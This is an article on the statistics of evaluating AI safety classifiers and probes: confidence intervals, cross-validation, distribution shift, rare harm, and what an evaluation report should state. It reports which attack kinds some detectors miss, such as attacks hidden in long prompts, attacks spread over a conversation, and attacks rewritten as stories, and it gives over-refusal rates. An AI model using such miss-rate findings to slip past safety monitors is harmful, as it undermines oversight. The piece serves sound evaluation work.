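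Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false alarms at or below 0.1% on validation data. Their test set has about 1,000 harmless examples, including both text and images. Even if all 1,000 were images, zero false alarms would only show that the rate is below about 0.37%, nearly four times the limit. Confirming 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless images with no false alarms.

A detector can meet a false-alarm limit on validation data without being certified to meet it. The validation set has more than 15,000 harmless examples. If a team used 15,000 of them to set one threshold, 15 false alarms would be exactly 0.1%, but the certification rule would allow only eight. One version of the detector met the 0.1% limit in validation but had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on the test set's text inputs. That estimate is rough because it is based on at most about five false alarms among at most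 1,000 harmless texts. Azov and colleagues warn that the rate may change when the inputs differ from the validation data.

### From test sets to user traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of classifiers to block requests and answers about chemical weapons, using data that Anthropic generated from written rules about what to allow and block. When they ran the classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points.

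The paper uses the symmetric formula to plot a 95% interval for this result but doesn't report the endpoints. A rise of 0.38 percentage points corresponds to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. If we treat the conversations as independent, the exact interval is 0.23% to 0.59%, while the symmetric formula gives 0.21% to 0.55%.

Other harmless inputs gave very different rates:

| Harmless inputs | Blocked by the classifiers |
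| --- | --- |
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at graduate level | 26.05% |

The rate on the GPQA questions is nearly 70 times the rise on ordinary traffic. If a tenth of a service's users asked questions like those, and the rest behaved like Claude.ai users, the classifiers would block about 2.9% of harmless requests. That is five times the upper end of the exact interval, and no plausible correction for covariance would widen the interval that far.

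The refusal rate depends as much on the rules and thresholds as on the users. Sharma and colleagues tuned an earlier prototype to resist attacks, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version with improved training but similar rules refused about 1.74%.

The newer design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has more evidence from real use. It puts a linear probe in front of a larger classifier. The system ran in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without blocking anything, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%.

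Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Users do get fewer refusals, but the new design probably accounts for only part of the drop. In the same paper, a retrained system with the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic. Thresholds, training data and traffic had all changed since the 0.38% was measured. The 0.05% is also a refusal rate rather than a false-alarm rate, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful.

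A change of population can also lower the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

### Testing on populations that differ on purpose

To evaluate Gemini probes for cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues at Google used separate prompts for training, validation and testing instead of cross-validation, and deliberately drew them from different sources. For example, the ordinary traffic in the test set consists entirely of coding prompts, which are excluded from the ordinary traffic in the validation set. To choose the threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2.

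The table compares the probe that the team selected for further experiments with a simple linear probe:

| Test set | Error | Selected probe | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Very long coding prompts | False alarms | 1.23% | 0.5% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 11.48% | 8.20% |
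| Short attacks | Misses | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | Misses | 42.46% | 47.56% |

The linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Its training data included 1,928 short attacks and no long ones. If cross-validation on those 1,928 attacks had given the same 13.69% miss rate, the naive standard error would have been 0.8 points. With any allowance for covariance, 99% would still have been far outside the interval, because the folds contained no long attacks.

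Some of these rates come from small samples. Kramár and colleagues' false-alarm rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so there were apparently 61 such conversations, of which the selected probe flagged seven. The exact interval for its false-alarm rate is 4.7% to 22%. The selected probe appears worse than the linear probe, which has a rate of 8.20%, but they differ by only two conversations.

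The paper's error bars for overall test error don't cover this kind of uncertainty. For a probe, they show how much the result would vary if the team trained probes on another 100 random seeds and again picked the best on validation data. For a language model used as a classifier, they show only the sampling error from the finite test set, which the probe's bars leave out. The two kinds of bar therefore aren't directly comparable, even though they appear in the same chart.

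### When harm is rare

The mix of harmful and harmless cases also changes between test and deployment. In the running example, a quarter of the prompts are harmful. The classifiers raise 98 alarms, of which 92 (94%) are correct.

Now suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, and that both error rates stay the same. A million prompts include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 92 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or 19,998. Only 92 of the 20,090 alarms, about 0.5%, are correct.

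Uncertainty in the miss rate hardly affects the share of alarms that are correct. As the miss rate rises across its exact interval, from 3.5% to 15.2%, the share falls only from 0.48% to 0.42%. The false-alarm rate matters more: across its interval of 0.7% to 4.3%, the share falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. The frequency of harmful prompts matters most, and operators seldom know it well. The share is 4.4% if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and 0.05% if one in 100,000 is.

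If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct. Certifying a threshold at that rate would take more than 32,000 independent harmless prompts. An operator can collect that many from ordinary traffic, but a team with a few hundred labelled prompts can't make up the shortfall by cross-validating them.

Low accuracy among alarms may be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm. The probe in the system by Cunningham and colleagues sends 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and nearly all of those alarms could acceptably be false. Wrongly refusing a request does more harm. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one refusal in five was correct.

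Because harmful prompts are rare, false alarms are much easier to measure in real traffic than misses, which are very hard to measure. Nearly all flagged prompts are harmless, so the share of traffic that the filter flags, 2.009% in the example, is almost the same as its false-alarm rate. The eight harmful prompts it misses are among about 980,000 that it lets through, so reviewers would have to read about 122,000 unflagged prompts for each miss they found. Operators therefore have to estimate miss rates mainly from attacks they write or collect themselves, and real attackers will look for kinds of attack that those collections lack.

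## What an evaluation report should state

Readers can allow for small counts, tuning and unusual test prompts only if the team describes them. Existing guidance on reporting machine learning results covers part of this, but most of it is written for people who test a finished model and so doesn't explain how training affects the error bar.

### What existing guidance asks for

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejects any paper without its checklist. In the 2026 version, authors must say whether they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for their main claims. Those who do should name the source of variation (such as the train/test split or the random starting weights) and explain the calculation and its assumptions. They should also say whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values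 such as negative error rates. A separate question covers data splits and how the authors chose their settings.

The checklist doesn't mention cross-validation, retraining before deployment, or the target of an interval. Requiring the source of variation comes close to requiring the target, but a team could comply by writing "standard error over 400 held-out predictions, assuming independence", even though that assumption is false for cross-validation.

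*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a random sample from a much larger population. The test score then estimates one finished model's average score over that whole population. Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, plus the number of groups if some questions are related. On one reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

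Miller's formula for groups, applied to cross-validation with each fold as a group, leaves out the between-fold covariance, as the fold-spread standard error does. With equal folds, the formula gives the fold-spread standard error multiplied by √((K − 1)/K), which is 0.89 for five folds. If the running example's 14 errors fall into the folds as 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3, the result is 0.42 points, less than half the naive standard error.

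In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to Miller's use of the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the symmetric interval in large samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. For 8 misses in 100, the Bayesian interval is 4.2% to 15.0% and the Wilson interval is 4.1% to 15.0%.

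When the questions came in groups, only the intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. That comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the simulations drew the true rates from the distribution the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the symmetric ones.

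Software now makes the better intervals easy to compute. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that calculates Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and group-based intervals from a table with one row per test item. The table has columns for the item, model and score, and optional columns for the subset and repeat number, but none for the fold or training set. If a team used the library to calculate a Wilson interval from its 400 held-out errors, the library would treat them as 400 independent results from one model.

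In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested. A second NIST publication, summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommends stating whether a score refers to the fixed benchmark or the wider population, because two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST still lists how to identify, quantify and communicate sources of uncertainty as an open question.

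The UK and US institutes also belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using a few items for exploration, 70–80% of the data for tuning and 20–30% for a final evaluation, with no overlap, and reporting results with standard errors or intervals. The percentages are for evaluators who adjust prompts and settings, not for teams that train a classifier, and the document notes that the absolute size of each set matters more. It does not cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results.

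Miller's note, its two successors, the network's document and NIST's summaries don't discuss cross-validation or retraining. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh do discuss retraining. They explain that an error bar for one fitted model doesn't show how well the method would work if the model were retrained, and they suggest using the standard deviation of performance across fits for that.

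### What medicine adds

Medical researchers have more experience with reporting standards for classifiers. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals when companies submit AI-enabled devices for approval. They also distinguish uncertainty about a trained model from uncertainty about a learning procedure, but their study covers only trained models.

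Under STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic tests, a study should include a table of test results against true diagnoses, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*. For a safety classifier, that table would contain the numbers of misses, false alarms and correct labels. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the newer version for AI, STARD-AI, also covers where the data came from, how people labelled them and how the test performed on outside data.

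The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest medical counterpart to guidance for a cross-validated safety classifier. It covers both developing and evaluating clinical prediction models built with regression or machine learning.

### Nine items to report

A report on a cross-validated safety classifier should give:

1. The target. An interval can have good coverage for the average error of the fold classifiers and poor coverage for the error of the deployed one.
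2. The number of errors and cases in each class. Readers can then compute their own intervals and work out what share of alarms would be correct when harmful prompts are rarer.
3. The number of folds and repetitions, and which prompts the team kept together. The number of folds determines how much data each classifier trained on, and the grouping shows whether it had already seen variants of its test prompts.
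4. Every setting that the team tuned, and the data it used. Choices made on the reported folds bias the error rate downwards.
5. How the team set the operating threshold. A threshold chosen on the test scores usually makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms look better than it will be on new prompts.
6. The interval method and its main assumption. A reader who knows that a Wilson interval assumes independent errors can tell that it is probably too narrow for cross-validation.
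7. What the interval leaves out. Many readers will otherwise assume that it covers all the uncertainty, including the effects of retraining and of new kinds of attack.
8. Whether the team retrained the classifier before deployment. If it did, nobody has tested the deployed classifier on prompts outside its training data.
9. The population that the team sampled, and how it differs from real use. Changing the population can move an error rate much further than the width of any interval.

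If space is very short, items 2, 8 and 9 should come first. A statistician can reconstruct a reasonable interval from the counts, but can't tell from them whether the team retrained the classifier or where the prompts came from.

### The same result, reported two ways

Papers often report a result like the running example's in a single line:

> Accuracy: 96.5% ± 0.9 (5-fold cross-validation).

The accuracy would be the same if the classifiers missed 14 of the 100 harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones, or if they missed no harmful prompts and flagged 14 benign ones. An operator would probably treat these as three very different filters.

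The "± 0.9" is also ambiguous. It could be the naive standard error of 0.92 points, which gives a 95% interval of 94.7% to 98.3% for accuracy. It could also be the half-width of a 95% interval. If the folds have 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 errors, 1.96 times the fold-spread standard error is also 0.92 points, and the interval is only 95.6% to 97.4%.

A fuller version could read as follows. The details of the tuning, threshold and sources are invented.

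> In 5-fold cross-validation, our filters missed 8 of 100 harmful prompts (8%; 95% interval 3.2% to 18.8%) and flagged 6 of 300 benign ones (2%; 0.7% to 5.7%). These rates estimate the average error of our training procedure with 320 training prompts. We used Wilson intervals and halved both sample sizes because cross-validated errors are not independent. We chose the factor of two by judgement. Without halving, the intervals would be 4.1% to 15.0% and 0.9% to 4.3%. We ran the folds once, with the same class mix in each, and found no prompts that shared a template. We chose the probe's layer by cross-validation inside each training set and fixed the threshold at 0.5 in advance. We then retrained the filter on all 400 prompts for deployment and have not tested it on new ones. The intervals don't account for the difference between this filter's error and the procedure's average. Our red team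 wrote the harmful prompts, all in English, and the benign ones are a random sample of one week's traffic. Harmful prompts are much rarer in real traffic than in our data, and attackers may use methods that our team didn't think of.

Halving the sample sizes is appropriate if covariance doubles the variance. With the factor of 2.65 from the hardest simulation by Bates and colleagues, the interval for the miss rate would widen to 2.8%–21.0%. A strongly regularised probe may need a factor much smaller than two. The paragraph gives the counts and the unadjusted intervals so that readers can apply a different factor.

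### Choosing a design by sample size

The number of independent harmful cases should determine the design, because harmless cases are usually easy to collect. If red-teamers wrote many variants of each attack, the team should count attacks instead of prompts, unless it has evidence that the variants fail independently.

| Independent harmful cases | Design | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 or more | Keep a separate test set with at least 150 of them | Error rates with Wilson or exact intervals |
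| 30 to 500 | Cross-validate | Error rates with widened intervals |
| Fewer than 30 | Cross-validate | Counts only, such as "missed 3 of 20" |

The cut-offs are rules of thumb. The first is based on Anglin's figure of 145 harmful examples, the number needed to estimate a 90% detection rate to within five points. With 500 harmful prompts, a team can hold out 150 and still train on 350. If a quarter of its prompts are harmful, it has 2,000 in total and trains on 1,400. Training on 1,400 instead of 2,000 raises the error rate by about 0.04 points on one of the earlier learning curves and 0.4 points on the other.

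Cross-validation would still give a narrower interval for the miss rate in that case. The 500 cross-validated harmful prompts count as 250 after halving, compared with 150 in the test set. But the test set measures the error of one finished classifier without any guess about covariance, which seems worth the loss of precision. If the team retrains on all 2,000 prompts afterwards, it should say so.

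In the middle range, how a team should widen the interval depends on how much compute training takes. A team with a probe on stored activations can run the nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues. A team that fine-tunes a language model can instead halve the sample sizes used to compute the interval. But if fine-tuning sometimes fails, the team should deploy a classifier it has tested, even if the test set is small.

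With fewer than 30 harmful cases, a widened interval does no harm but is of little use. For 3 misses in 30, halving the sample size in the calculation gives an interval of 2% to 34%. Most of that width depends on a guess about covariance, and the counts alone already show that the sample is tiny.

The team should set aside fresh harmless prompts for setting the threshold, however many harmful prompts it has. A false-alarm budget of 1% requires at least 299 harmless prompts. The team can run the deployed classifier and all five fold classifiers on these same prompts and use the same rule to set a separate threshold for each. The cross-validated miss rate then describes filters with the same false-alarm budget as the deployed filter, even if the classifiers' scores are on slightly different scales.

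### Are test data too precious to set aside?

For harmful prompts, a small team has good reason to use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. Cross-validation would be as imprecise as an 80/20 hold-out only if covariance multiplied its variance by five, which is almost twice the factor in the hardest simulation.

The argument is weaker for prompts that the team hasn't collected yet. Red-teamers usually keep finding new attacks, and the team can test the deployed filter on each new batch before adding it to the training data. This delays training a little but doesn't use up any labels. If the filter missed 4 of 50 new harmful prompts, the Wilson interval would be 3.2% to 18.8%. The widened interval from the 100 cross-validated prompts is the same, but the new one applies to the deployed filter and doesn't require guessing the covariance.

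A new batch of test prompts can be unrepresentative. If red-teamers rewrote each prompt until it got past the filter, the miss rate on that batch would be close to 100% and would be a poor estimate of the miss rate on ordinary attacks. The team should therefore have people write the test prompts without access to the filter, and report how the prompts were chosen.

### Will anyone read it?

Longer reporting requirements may discourage people from following them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of reporting guidelines in health care, lists STARD-AI's length as a limitation of the guideline and a possible barrier to its use.

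But authors often leave out short items too. Anglin informally searched for psychology articles that reported how well language models performed as classifiers, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. *TRIAGE*, on the assessment of clinical AI, notes that diagnostic papers frequently omit how the authors chose the threshold and where the data came from. The review of lung sound classifiers found that many studies didn't give enough figures to reconstruct the table of correct and incorrect results, which has only four numbers, so length can't be the main reason for leaving it out.

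A team can meet both concerns by putting the most important facts in a short summary:

> In 5-fold cross-validation, our filters missed 8 of 100 harmful prompts (95% interval 3% to 19%) and flagged 6 of 300 benign ones (1% to 6%). We have since retrained the filter on all 400 prompts and have not tested it on new ones.

The full paragraph can go in the methods section or an appendix. The team could also publish a file with one row per held-out prompt, giving its true class, score, fold, repetition and template. This would let readers try other thresholds and recalculate the intervals by template without the team releasing the text of dangerous prompts. Readers would have to trust the template labels, however, because they couldn't search for near-copies without the text.
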